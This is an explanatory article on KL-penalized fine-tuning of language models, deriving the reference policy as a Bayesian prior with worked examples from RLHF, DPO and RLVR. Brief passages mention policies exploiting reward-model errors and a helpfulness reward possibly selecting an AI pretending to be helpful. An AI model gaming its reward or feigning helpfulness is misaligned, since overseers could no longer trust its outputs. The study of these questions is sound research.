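# The reference policy as a hidden prior in KL-regularized fine-tuning

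## The KL penalty and the models used as reference

Large language models learn most of what they know in pretraining, by predicting the next piece of text in a very large corpus. Developers then fine-tune them, training them further to follow instructions, write in a preferred style or solve problems correctly. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, some procedure scores each one, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely.

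Most recipes also penalize the model for moving away from the reference policy, a frozen copy of an earlier model. Developers subtract from the score a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. They give mostly practical reasons for this KL penalty, but it also makes the reference policy work like a prior in Bayesian statistics. The ideal result of penalized training is the reference policy reweighted by the score, so the reference policy determines how probable each answer is before the score is applied.

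### A language model as a distribution over responses

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response y, made of T tokens, is the product of those step-by-step probabilities:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(y_T|x, y₁ … y_T₋₁)

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here the action is the entire response, so "policy" and "language model" mean the same thing.

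The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. If a model gives every token in a 200-token answer, roughly a long paragraph, a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.9²⁰⁰, less than one in a billion. At 0.5 per token, it is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. Such a low probability doesn't mean the answer is bad, because the total probability is spread over an enormous number of possible answers. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows around 10¹¹³ different passages of just 24 tokens. A single response's probability therefore means little on its own. It is more useful to look at ratios, which show how much more likely one response is than another, or how much more likely the same response is under one model than under another.

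### The objective, term by term

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the penalized objective in its usual form:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

The reward r(x, y) is a numerical score for response y to prompt x. E is the average over training prompts and the responses that the current policy π generates for them. Without the second term, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response to each prompt.

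The KL divergence compares π with the reference policy π_ref. For each response that π might write, take the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), then average these logarithms, weighting each response by its probability under π. A case with only two possible responses is small enough to do by hand. Say the reference gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the trained policy gives 0.5 to each:

KL(π‖π_ref) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.5 × (−0.588) + 0.5 × 1.609 ≈ 0.511

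The divergence is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The order of the two models matters. The reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), averages over the trained policy's responses, while the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the reference's. In the same example, the forward KL is 0.368.

The KL penalty is larger when a policy puts most of its probability on responses that are unlikely under the reference. Suppose the reference gives one response a probability of 0.9 and another a probability of 0.1. A policy that always gives the first response has a reverse KL of ln(1/0.9), or 0.105, while one that always gives the second has a reverse KL of ln(1/0.1), or 2.303. If the reference gave the second response a probability of exactly zero, any policy that ever produced it would have an infinite reverse KL.

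β, the penalty strength, converts nats into units of reward. With β = 0.1, moving from 0.9/0.1 to 0.5/0.5 costs 0.051. The move shifts 0.4 of the probability onto the second response, so it beats staying at the reference only if that response scores at least 0.13 higher than the first. With β = 1 the gap would have to be about 1.28.

Summing over 10¹¹³ passages is infeasible, so training code estimates the KL divergence from the responses that the policy samples. It computes the log ratio of each response by adding up the log ratios of its tokens. This takes an extra pass of the reference model over every sampled response, which *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) lists as a real computational burden at scale.

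### Where the penalty came from

The KL penalty was used to tune sequence models before today's language models existed. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, borrowed it from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent seeks reward while staying close to a "prior policy". They trained a small network on melodies from 30,000 songs, then used reinforcement learning to impose rules of composition, such as staying in key and not repeating one note too often. The prior was a frozen copy of the original network. The share of notes in excessively repeated runs fell from 63% to almost none, and listeners preferred the tuned melodies to the original network's. A comparison network trained on the rules alone drifted so far from the original network that the original gave its notes a typical probability of 0.026, about the same as choosing at random among the 38 possible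 actions.

Jaques and colleagues added the penalty because hand-written rewards are incomplete and "cannot be fully trusted", the data hold information no rule expresses, and the output should stay varied. In a second experiment, on generating drug-like molecules, the tuned network favoured simple molecules heavy in carbon, a side effect they traced partly to the reward and partly to the pretrained network, under which carbon was already very likely. This early work already used the word "prior", and the experiment gave the first hint that a tuned network can inherit unwanted preferences from one.

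*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied the penalty to a pretrained language model, GPT-2. People picked the best of four continuations of a passage, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices and supplied the reward. The penalty encouraged varied output and kept the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model had trained, since the reward model's scores are less reliable on unfamiliar text. The researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the writing coherent, while the labelers judged style.

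Removing the penalty showed how much the policy relied on the reference to keep its text coherent. In a test where an automatic sentiment classifier supplied the reward, the policy reached a score equivalent to 99.97% confidence that the text was positive, but it wrote gibberish, with nearly the same string of repeated words for every story opening. A bonus for varied output did not help, so the reference was contributing more than variety.

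The penalty also does not control what the fluent text is about. A coding error once flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL term, so training still kept the model writing natural language but now favored whatever labelers rated worst. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write explicit text in good English.

Both experiments are old and used small models on narrow tasks. Two of the reasons given for using a KL penalty in them are still the standard ones in training on human preferences: the penalty keeps the text fluent, and it keeps the samples within the range where the reward model is reliable.

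### RLHF, DPO and RLVR

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the setting that Ziegler and colleagues worked in, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, gave it the form that later work copied. There are three steps:

1. Contractors write good responses to prompts, about 13,000 prompts in this case, and the developers train a pretrained model (GPT-3) to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning, and the result is the SFT model.
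2. Labelers rank between four and nine model responses per prompt. A reward model learns from the rankings, so that a difference in reward corresponds to the odds that a person prefers one response to another. A lead of one point means a 73% chance.
3. The SFT model trains against the reward model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and pays a penalty at each token for departing from the SFT model. InstructGPT used β = 0.02. The stated aim was to limit over-optimization, in which a policy earns high scores by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

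Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, reaches for the same optimum without a reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. It works from pairs of responses, a preferred one y_w and a rejected one y_l, and minimizes this loss, where σ is the function that turns a score difference into a probability:

−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

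The direct preference optimization (DPO) loss has no separate KL term. Instead, it includes the reference through two ratios, which divide the policy's probability for the preferred and rejected responses by the reference's. When training starts from the reference, both ratios equal one, so their logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If β is 0.1 and the policy then doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls only to 0.626. The loss depends on how far each response's probability has moved relative to the reference, so it starts no lower when the reference already makes the preferred response a thousand times likelier than the rejected one.

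DPO and RLHF have the same optimum in theory but differ during training. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that the KL constraint in DPO holds only at the exact solution, whereas PPO applies the KL penalty at every step. They give this as the reason DPO overfits more easily.

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR). It kept the RLHF objective, including the KL term, but replaced the reward model with a function that checks whether a response is correct. According to *Sparsity Curse* (2026), this function may compare the final answer with a known one, apply a rule, or run a program against tests. RLVR is commonly used to train models on mathematics and code.

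To train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek sampled a group of answers to each question, rated each answer against the others in its group, and applied a KL penalty with β = 0.001 (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The penalty estimated the KL as u − ln u − 1, where u is π_ref/π for a sampled answer. This estimate has the same average as the plain log ratio but is never negative on a single sample, as the log ratio was above at −0.588. The two responses in the worked example give 0.212 and 0.809, whose mean is again 0.511.

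A checker also weakens one of the original reasons for the penalty. A program that compares two numbers stays just as accurate when the reasoning before the answer reads strangely, although a policy may still find ways to trick it. Some RLVR recipes from 2025 and 2026 therefore omit the reference policy. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) presents the penalized objective as standard, then sets β to zero, citing work from 2025.

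### The reference and the starting point

In RLHF and DPO, the reference is nearly always the SFT model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the usual practice, while *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) also allows the pretrained base model. DPO users sometimes have preference data but not the SFT model that produced the responses. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues train a model to imitate the preferred responses and use it as the reference.

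*CLIPO* (2026) notes that the reference in RLVR is usually the checkpoint from which the run began. That checkpoint varies widely between runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero began from a base model with no supervised fine-tuning. The full DeepSeek-R1 alternated supervised and reinforcement stages, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes each reinforcement stage as starting from the previous stage's checkpoint. Under the usual convention, a later stage's reference would already contain the effects of earlier rewards.

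In all these arrangements, the same model is both the starting point for training and the reference for the KL penalty. Only its role as reference appears in the objective, so if optimization were perfect, two runs with the same reference, reward and β would end at the same policy wherever they started. Real runs stop early and learn only from the responses they sample, so the starting point also affects the final policy. When one model serves as both, it is hard to tell which role explains a given trait.

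| System | Starting point | Reference policy | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melody network (2016) | Network pretrained on songs | Frozen copy of the same | 0.5 |
| GPT-2 summarizers (2019) | GPT-2, adjusted to sample more conservatively | Frozen copy of the same | 0.1 and 0.03 |
| InstructGPT (2022) | GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning | Frozen copy of the same | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | Base model | The policy's own recent copy, renewed every 400 steps | 0.001 |

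The values of β are not comparable across rows, because the rewards have different scales. The melody network lost 100 points for each excessively repeated note, while Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward to a variance of one.

A reference model can be chosen for ordinary practical reasons, as it was for InstructGPT. OpenAI used one model as both the starting point and the reference, and trained it separately from the SFT model it evaluated as a baseline. This model had two passes over the demonstrations instead of sixteen, with 10% pretraining text mixed in because the mixture helped PPO training. Reinforcement learning lowered the model's scores on some public benchmarks, and increasing β never fully restored them. In this one case, the researchers also tried measuring the penalty from the original GPT-3 instead of the starting model, and got similar results. That comparison covers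 only the attempt to restore benchmark scores, so it is weak evidence that the choice of reference makes no difference elsewhere.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero updated its reference during training, so that over 10,400 steps the reference was never more than 400 steps old. The penalty therefore limited how far the policy moved between updates but put no fixed limit on its total distance from the base model. This is closer to how PPO worked before it was applied to language models. According to *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025), classical PPO measures change from the previous version of the policy, and preference training departed from this by anchoring every update to one initial SFT model.

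## How the reference policy becomes a Bayesian prior

For a given reward, reference policy and β, exactly one policy maximizes the KL-penalized objective. Its exact formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, the rule for updating a probability based on evidence.

### Deriving the target distribution

Take a single prompt x and let π be any probability distribution over responses, leaving aside whether a neural network could represent it. With the averages written out as sums over all responses y, the objective is

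J(π) = Σ π(y|x) · r(x, y) − β Σ π(y|x) · ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Both sums weight each response by π(y|x), so they combine into one. The reward can then move inside the logarithm, because r/β equals ln exp(r/β):

J(π) = −β Σ π(y|x) · ln[π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β))]

This would be a KL divergence if the lower half of the fraction were a probability distribution. It isn't one yet, since its values don't add up to one. Dividing by their total, Z(x), fixes that and gives the target distribution π*:

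Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Replacing the lower half of the fraction with Z(x) · π*(y|x) leaves ln Z(x) as a separate term. It is the same for every response, so it comes out of the sum:

J(π) = −β · KL(π‖π*) + β · ln Z(x)

The term β · ln Z(x) does not depend on π. The KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only policy that maximizes the objective. The original reward with a penalty on distance from the reference policy is therefore equivalent to a constant minus a penalty on distance from the target distribution π*.

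Suppose the prompt is a mathematics problem with three possible answers, where A is a common mistake and B and C are correct solutions by different methods. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and a checker gives them rewards 0, 1 and 1. At β = 1, the weight exp(r/β) is 1 for the mistake and 2.718 for a correct answer. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these weights gives 0.90, 0.245 and 0.027, and dividing by their total, Z = 1.172, gives target probabilities of about 0.77, 0.21 and 0.02. At β = 0.1, a correct answer's weight rises to about 22,000, and the target probabilities become 0.0004, 0.90 and 0.10.

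The values of the objective at β = 1 confirm the result. A policy that stays at the reference has an average reward of 0.10 and no penalty. One that always answers B has a reward of 1 and a penalty of ln(1/0.09), or 2.41, for a total of −1.41. The target distribution has an average reward of 0.232 and a penalty of 0.073, for a total of 0.159, which is the logarithm of 1.172. Under the target distribution, the reward of each answer minus β times the log ratio of its probability to its reference probability is also 0.159, so shifting a little probability from one answer to another does not increase the objective.

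### The log-odds identity

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for a real language model. Comparing two responses removes it. Dividing π*(y₁|x) by π*(y₂|x) cancels Z(x), and taking logarithms gives

ln[π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x)] = ln[π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] + [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] / β

The log odds under the target distribution equal the log prior odds plus the reward difference divided by β. The prior odds of B against A are 1 to 10, so the log prior odds are −2.30. At β = 1, the reward difference adds 1, so the log odds become −1.30 and A is still nearly four times as likely as B. At β = 0.1, it adds 10, and B becomes about 2,200 times as likely as A.

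B and C have the same reward. The penalty strength β only scales differences in reward, so B stays nine times as likely as C at every β. For C to become as likely as B, its reward would have to be higher by β · ln 9, which is 2.2 points at β = 1 and 0.22 at β = 0.1.

This matters a great deal when the reward only separates right answers from wrong ones, as in much of RLVR. All correct responses then get the same reward, so the target distribution keeps them in the same proportions as the reference. In the example, the total probability of a correct answer rises from 0.10 to 0.23 and then to 0.9996, while B's share of the correct answers remains 90%. Among correct responses, the target also keeps the reference's mix of anything else the checker does not score, such as the method of proof or the length and tone of the explanation. An answer with zero probability under the reference stays at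 zero however high its reward.

The identity also explains the DPO loss. It can be rearranged to show that the difference between two responses' rewards is β times the difference between their log ratios of π* to π_ref. Rafailov and colleagues replace π* with the policy being trained and substitute the result into the formula that predicts which response a person prefers. Their method therefore needs no reward model, and the reference policy appears in the loss.

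### Bayes' rule and the evidence lower bound

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by its likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. Dividing by the sum of these products over all hypotheses gives the posterior. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, match each part of this rule to a part of the target distribution.

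| Bayes' rule | KL-penalized training | Value for answer B at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | π_ref | 0.09 |
| Likelihood, up to a constant factor | exp(r/β) | 2.72 |
| Total probability of the evidence, up to the same factor | Z | 1.17 |
| Posterior | π* | 0.21 |

The constant factor is needed because a probability cannot exceed 1, and exp(1) is about 2.72. Korbak and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that rewards are never positive. They then introduce a binary variable O, which is 1 when the output is optimal, and define the probability that O = 1 given a response as exp(r), with β set to 1. In their example, the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive. Then exp(r) is the probability that the text is inoffensive, the sum Z is the probability that a random sample from the reference is inoffensive, and the posterior is the reference's distribution given that the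 text is inoffensive.

The A/B/C rewards fit this scheme if we subtract 1 from each. This leaves their differences unchanged, so π* stays the same. At β = 1, the likelihoods become 0.37, 1 and 1, and the total probability of the evidence is 0.43. The posterior probability of A is 0.90 × 0.37 / 0.43 ≈ 0.77, as before.

A posterior is often much easier to write down than to compute or sample from. Variational inference, a standard workaround, searches a family of manageable distributions for the one closest to the posterior. In fine-tuning, the family is every policy the network can represent, and the search is the training run. Closeness is measured by KL(π‖π*), which appears in the objective, as derived above.

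Statisticians usually reach the same place through a bound. They want the logarithm of the total probability of the evidence, here ln Z(x), but cannot compute the sum. They multiply and divide each term by π(y|x), which turns the sum into an average over the policy's own responses:

ln Z(x) = ln Σ π(y|x) · [π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / π(y|x)]

By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. Moving the logarithm inside the average therefore gives something no larger:

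ln Z(x) ≥ E[r(x, y)]/β − KL(π‖π_ref)

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, and multiplying it by β gives the KL-penalized objective. The gap between the two sides is KL(π‖π*). In the example at β = 1, ln Z is 0.159 and the reference policy gives a bound of 0.10. The gap of 0.059 is the KL divergence from the reference to the target. Training raises the bound, and since ln Z is fixed, every increase brings the policy closer to the posterior.

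### The case against pure reward maximization

Korbak and colleagues use this equivalence to argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong theory for KL-regularized fine-tuning, even though the procedure works. Without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, or on several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse. It would happen even if the learner had sampled every possible response and the reward captured human preferences perfectly, so they conclude that neither poor exploration nor a faulty reward is the cause. They cite reports of reduced fluency and variety in translation, summarization, story generation, dialogue, code generation and other tasks.

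This argument is more complicated when many texts tie for the highest reward. Khalifa and colleagues (2021) trained a language model with a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 for all others. The model ended up repeating the word as often as it could, even though a second mention earned nothing extra. A policy that spread its probability over varied sentences about Paris would have scored just as well. Pure reward maximization does not favor one of these policies over the other, and training produced a bad one. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy π* is unique, and it gives texts that mention Paris the same relative probabilities as the reference does.

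A more basic objection is that only the best output matters in some tasks, and Korbak and colleagues concede that this is arguably true of translation and summarization. They answer that a full distribution is still useful there, because developers can use it to measure the model's uncertainty, and because methods that draw many samples, such as voting among several answers, often do better than taking the single most probable output.

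They also offer what they call a double dissociation, which separates two possible causes by removing each in turn. Reward maximization without a KL term degrades the model. Generative distributional control, a non-reinforcement-learning method that minimizes the forward KL to a target distribution, performs comparably to KL-penalized training. They conclude that the success comes from matching a distribution rather than maximizing reward. In his thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) applied the idea to pretraining. He trained models to imitate web text conditioned on scores for how well it fits human preferences, and found that using feedback from the start tended to work better than adding it only in fine-tuning.

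Later practice gives less support to the half of the argument about removing the KL term. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, developers of reasoning models often dropped the KL penalty to improve learning. Regularization has since returned with large-scale tool use, but there it limits drift from the distribution that generated the samples rather than from a reference model. Reinforcement learning without a reference can evidently produce strong models when a program checks the answers. This weakens the claim that such training succeeds because the policy stays close to a reference, though it doesn't affect the derivation of π*.

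### Modelling, inference and filtering

The paper's most useful idea for tracing the influence of a reference policy is probably its separation of modelling from inference. Modelling means deciding which distribution the developers want, and inference means finding a way to sample from it. A tuned model can disappoint because the target distribution was wrong or because training did not get close to it, and these problems need different fixes. Korbak later remarked that modelling gets less attention because people rarely think of the target distribution as something they could write down and analyse. When developers don't write the target down, they make the reference policy part of it without examining that choice.

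Filtering shows the separation at its simplest. Suppose a dialogue system must never curse but may otherwise behave as before. Korbak and colleagues describe a target of this kind, in which a factor b(y) takes the place of exp(r/β). It equals 0 for a response with a curse word and 1 for any other:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · b(y) / Z(x)

In Bayesian terms this is hard evidence, which rules out some hypotheses and leaves the relative odds of the rest unchanged. Sampling from this target requires no training. A program can draw responses from the reference and discard any that contain a curse word. The remaining responses follow π* exactly.

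If the filter rejects A in the running example, B and C have probabilities 0.90 and 0.10, almost the same as the target at β = 0.1. The program needs ten attempts on average, because only a tenth of the reference's answers pass. A softer filter that always accepts B and C, and accepts A with probability 0.37, reproduces the target at β = 1. It needs 2.3 attempts on average and again gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.77, 0.21 and 0.02. Fine-tuning does the work of filtering during training, so the finished model produces such responses at the first attempt. If training were perfect, a user could not tell the model's samples from filtered samples of the reference.

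Korbak and colleagues call their account preliminary. It takes the reward as given, including its errors. People also disagree about what they want, and in the two studies the paper cites, annotators agreed with one another on 68% and 72% of comparisons. Korbak and colleagues add that the Bayesian view offers little help in choosing settings such as β. They say it also does not yet explain why Bai and colleagues (2022) found that average reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence during training.

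The formula for π* produces such a square root in the special case where rewards follow a normal distribution under the reference, with standard deviation σ. Reweighting by exp(r/β) then raises the average reward by σ²/β and produces a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain equals σ · √(2 · KL). But this relation compares the exact optima for different values of β. Bai and colleagues followed runs during training, and a run need not pass through those optima before it converges.

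### Control as inference

The variable O comes from control as inference, a framework that Korbak and colleagues take from Sergey Levine's 2018 tutorial. In this framework, one assumes that the agent acted optimally and infers which actions it probably took, whereas in ordinary planning one looks for the actions that lead to the highest reward. The inference starts from a prior over behaviour, and the reward determines how strongly each course of action fits the assumption that the agent acted optimally. KL control, the source of Jaques and colleagues' penalty, also starts from a prior policy.

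Writing a single response is an easy case for this framework. Each new state is just the earlier text plus the latest token, so the only randomness comes from the policy's own sampling. When a model calls a search engine or talks with a person, the replies add randomness from outside the policy, and conditioning on success can go wrong. In a comment on Levine's derivation, Korbak describes the resulting "optimism bias", in which the agent in effect assumes that each action will lead to the best next state, however unlikely that state is. He adds that most of the tutorial deals with this problem.

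A choice between two actions shows how large the error can be. The prior favours neither action, and β = 0.1. One action always earns 0.6. The other is a gamble that earns 1 or 0 with equal chance, so its average is 0.5. Conditioning on success weights the safe action by exp(6), about 403, and the gamble by the average of exp(10) and exp(0), about 11,000. This makes the gamble 27 times as likely as the safe action, because the calculation conditions on good luck as well as good choices. The KL-penalized objective avoids this error if the penalty and the optimization apply only to the agent's choices. The policy then depends on each action's average reward, and the safe action is 2.7 times as likely as the gamble.

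KL-penalized training is exactly equivalent to Bayesian conditioning for single responses with a fixed reward. For agents acting in an uncertain environment, the equivalence requires an extra rule that evidence about success may update the policy but not beliefs about the environment.

### Where the analogy is loose

In statistics, a likelihood comes from a model of how the data arose, and the data determine how strong the evidence is. The weight exp(r/β) does not come from such a model. Developers choose β, often by trying several values, and their choice can make the same human judgements count as weak or overwhelming evidence. In InstructGPT's reward model, a one-point lead means odds of 2.7 to 1 that a person prefers the higher-scoring response. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the same lead multiplies a response's odds under the target distribution by exp(50), about 5 × 10²¹, which is far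 more than the information in any labeler's preference could justify.

In *Interactions with other approaches*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues look for rewards that would make the likelihood reading more literal. They suggest asking people how probable it is that an output has some property, such as being true, and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. At β = 1, exp(r) is then the estimated probability, and the target distribution is the reference policy conditioned on the property. Where this isn't possible, they recommend at least a bounded reward, which limits how far any response can move from its prior odds. A reader commenting on their essay compared the weak penalties used in practice to updating on a pretend dataset in which every example appears 50 times. This is exact for β = 0.02, since exp(50r) is the likelihood exp(r) counted 50 times.

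The word "prior" is also used loosely here. A Bayesian prior normally expresses a degree of belief that a hypothesis is true, whereas a reference probability of 0.90 for A means that the model writes A nine times in ten. The two readings may nearly agree on a factual question for which the model is well calibrated, but the choice between a formal and a casual opening involves no hypothesis that could be true or false. The mathematics of updating is the same in both cases, but the usual reason for respecting a prior, that somebody had grounds for believing it, doesn't carry over.

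Finally, real training may never reach π*. Korbak and colleagues point out that the target distribution can lie outside the set that the network can represent. Developers also need a way to minimize the loss. In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) accept the Bayesian derivation but note that the reward model scores only finished text, so the score gives no direct gradient for the network's token probabilities. Developers therefore use algorithms such as PPO, which can be unstable. Across sweeps of training settings with a 7-billion-parameter model, 37% of RLHF runs diverged and only 15% raised the reward.

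SuperHF, the method Mukobi and colleagues propose, samples a batch of responses, keeps the best according to the reward model, and fine-tunes on those with a forward KL penalty to the original model. They describe each step as a heuristic Bayesian update, but using forward instead of reverse KL changes the solution. For a fixed set of selected responses, the minimum of their loss is a weighted average of the selected distribution and the original one. Averaging keeps some probability on bad answers that the original model often gives, whereas multiplying by exp(r/β), as the reverse KL solution does, can reduce that probability almost to zero. The Bayesian form therefore depends on the reverse KL and does not follow from every penalty that keeps a model near its starting point.

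Even a successful run may miss part of the target distribution. In the running example at β = 0.1, the exact optimum scores 0.770 and a policy that always answers B scores 0.759. Dropping C altogether lowers the score by only about 0.011, a difference that could easily be lost in training noise. Hubinger and colleagues treat the narrowness often seen in models after reinforcement learning as a sign of departure from the Bayesian limit. They attribute it to the direction of the divergence, which ensures that the model's outputs have reasonable probability under the target but doesn't ensure that the model produces everything the target allows unless the limit is reached.

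### Principle or hack

When Korbak posted the argument on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, readers largely accepted the mathematics but disagreed about whether the posterior was desirable. Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, agreed that separating modelling from inference was valuable. But he thought developers should often aim for a policy with no randomness, because the best action is not random. If they want ten varied samples, he argued, they should reward variety directly, for example by scoring each attempt on whether it solves a problem that the earlier attempts did not. Staying close to the distribution of web text seemed to him "more of a hack".

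Kirk, then a doctoral student working on reinforcement learning, argued that interactive tasks call for an optimal policy rather than a generative model, because a model that sends queries to a search engine or holds a conversation has to respond to what comes back. He added that future systems that raise safety concerns would probably also act over many steps. Korbak replied that one can view such a policy as a separate distribution for each situation, each liable to collapse onto a single best action, and granted that this is arguably the desired result in reinforcement learning. He attributed the remaining disagreement to the philosophical question of whether a language model should be a decision-maker acting in the world or a model of a distribution over texts. He suggested that closeness to human writing might have value in itself for a conversational source of knowledge and common sense.

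Kirk answered that the paper had never made this motivation clear. Collapse onto a bad output is harmful, and early collapse can stall learning, but neither fact shows that collapse onto the best output is harmful. He regarded the KL term as an "optimisation hack" and left open the empirical question of whether people had wanted the Bayesian posterior all along. Kirk seems to be right on this point, because the derivation proves that π* maximizes the objective but does not show that the objective is the right one to maximize. The later spread of reasoning models trained without a reference penalty fits his view and Christiano's, at least for problems whose answers a program can check.

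The case for staying close is stronger where the reward is unreliable. InstructGPT's penalty was meant to limit over-optimization of the reward model, an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. Christiano valued the KL penalty for keeping exploration going and for slowing the policy down enough that the reward model could keep up. Another commenter argued that if developers never learn to give good feedback on goals such as telling the truth, staying close to existing data is an important protection against optimizing for bad feedback. Korbak suggested that web text may already reflect human preferences approximately, in which case the reward model only has to judge familiar kinds of text and supply a correction. He added that a Bayesian shouldn't trust the reward model blindly and should keep some prior.

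That defence supports having a prior, but it doesn't show that a particular reference policy is a good one. The defence also may not require an explicit penalty. Jacob Hilton, another participant, expected that if developers optimize the policy only a little, any reasonable method of limiting its change would work, including PPO's limit on the size of each update. Korbak replied that early stopping and PPO's limits are implicit KL penalties, so one can still see them as updating a prior. Hubinger and colleagues do not believe that the formal convergence result holds for these implicit penalties, though they think the practical difference may be small.

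The commenter who worried about bad feedback also gave a reason for staying close to the reference policy that doesn't depend on rewards being unreliable. Suppose a model is meant to predict the world, and developers want its predictions under some condition, such as "the following text is helpful". Training with a KL penalty then extracts a conditional distribution from the predictor, and developers want to keep the prior. Hubinger and colleagues build on this idea with the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis", which says that the tuned model is well described as a predictor conditioned on something. They leave open whether this is true of real systems.

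Even if it is true, they warn, developers may not know which condition they have imposed. A reward for the presence of a cat in a camera image corresponds to a clear condition. A reward for beauty might condition the model on a more beautiful world, on the particular rater's taste, or on an author who wants the rater's approval. A reward for helpfulness might select a helpful AI or an AI pretending to be helpful. If both kinds of AI earn the same reward and the reference policy produces responses from the first nine times as often as from the second, the log-odds identity implies that the exact optimum keeps that nine-to-one ratio at every β.

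## How the penalty strength weighs the prior against the reward

In the log-odds identity, the reward difference between two responses is divided by β and added to their log prior odds, so β sets how much reward it takes to move the odds away from the reference policy. A reward lead of β raises a response's log odds under the target distribution by one nat. A response needs a lead of β · ln 10 for its odds against another response to be ten times what they were under the reference policy. That lead is 2.3 points at β = 1, 0.23 at β = 0.1 and 0.0023 at β = 0.001.

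The odds of one response over another grow exponentially with the difference in their rewards, so when β is small, even a slight difference can change the odds enormously. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) consider two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy and whose rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, the target distribution makes the better response about 2.7 × 10⁴³ times as likely as the worse one.

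### The scale of the reward

The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward and β by the same positive number scales the whole objective by that number, so the same policy still maximizes it. For example, rewards between 0 and 1 with β = 0.01 have the same target distribution as those rewards multiplied by 100 with β = 1.

Some algorithms rescale the reward during training. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that, for large groups, this division has the same effect as multiplying β by the standard deviation.

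When a checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the policy is right with probability p, the reward's standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). That is 0.5 for a prompt the policy solves half the time, and about 0.1 for one it solves 99% or 1% of the time. The effective penalty is therefore about five times as strong on the first prompt, although the developer set a single β. It also weakens as the policy's success rate on a given prompt rises from 50% to 99%.

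In DPO, the preference data set the reward scale. A 73% preference corresponds to a one-point reward lead. To fit it exactly, the policy has to shift the pair's log odds by 1/β from their value under the reference, which is 10 nats at β = 0.1 and 100 nats at β = 0.01.

### The crossover value

Suppose y₁ is a common response and y₂ a rarer but better one. They are equally likely under the target distribution when the reward term exactly cancels the log prior odds. Solving for β gives the crossover value:

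β_c = [r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)] / ln[π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)]

Above β_c the common response remains the likelier of the two, and below it the better one overtakes.

GX-Chen and colleagues test this in a small simulation with two high-reward modes. The common mode has a reward of 0.75 and a log probability of −4.05 under the reference, and the rarer one has a reward of 1.0 and a log probability of −5.95. The reference therefore makes the common mode 6.7 times as likely as the rarer one. The reward difference is 0.25 and the log prior odds are 1.90, so the formula makes the two modes equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. It makes the rarer mode 0.79 times as likely as the common one at β = 0.15, and 1.8 times as likely at β = 0.10. As predicted, the more likely mode under the trained policies changed between those two settings.

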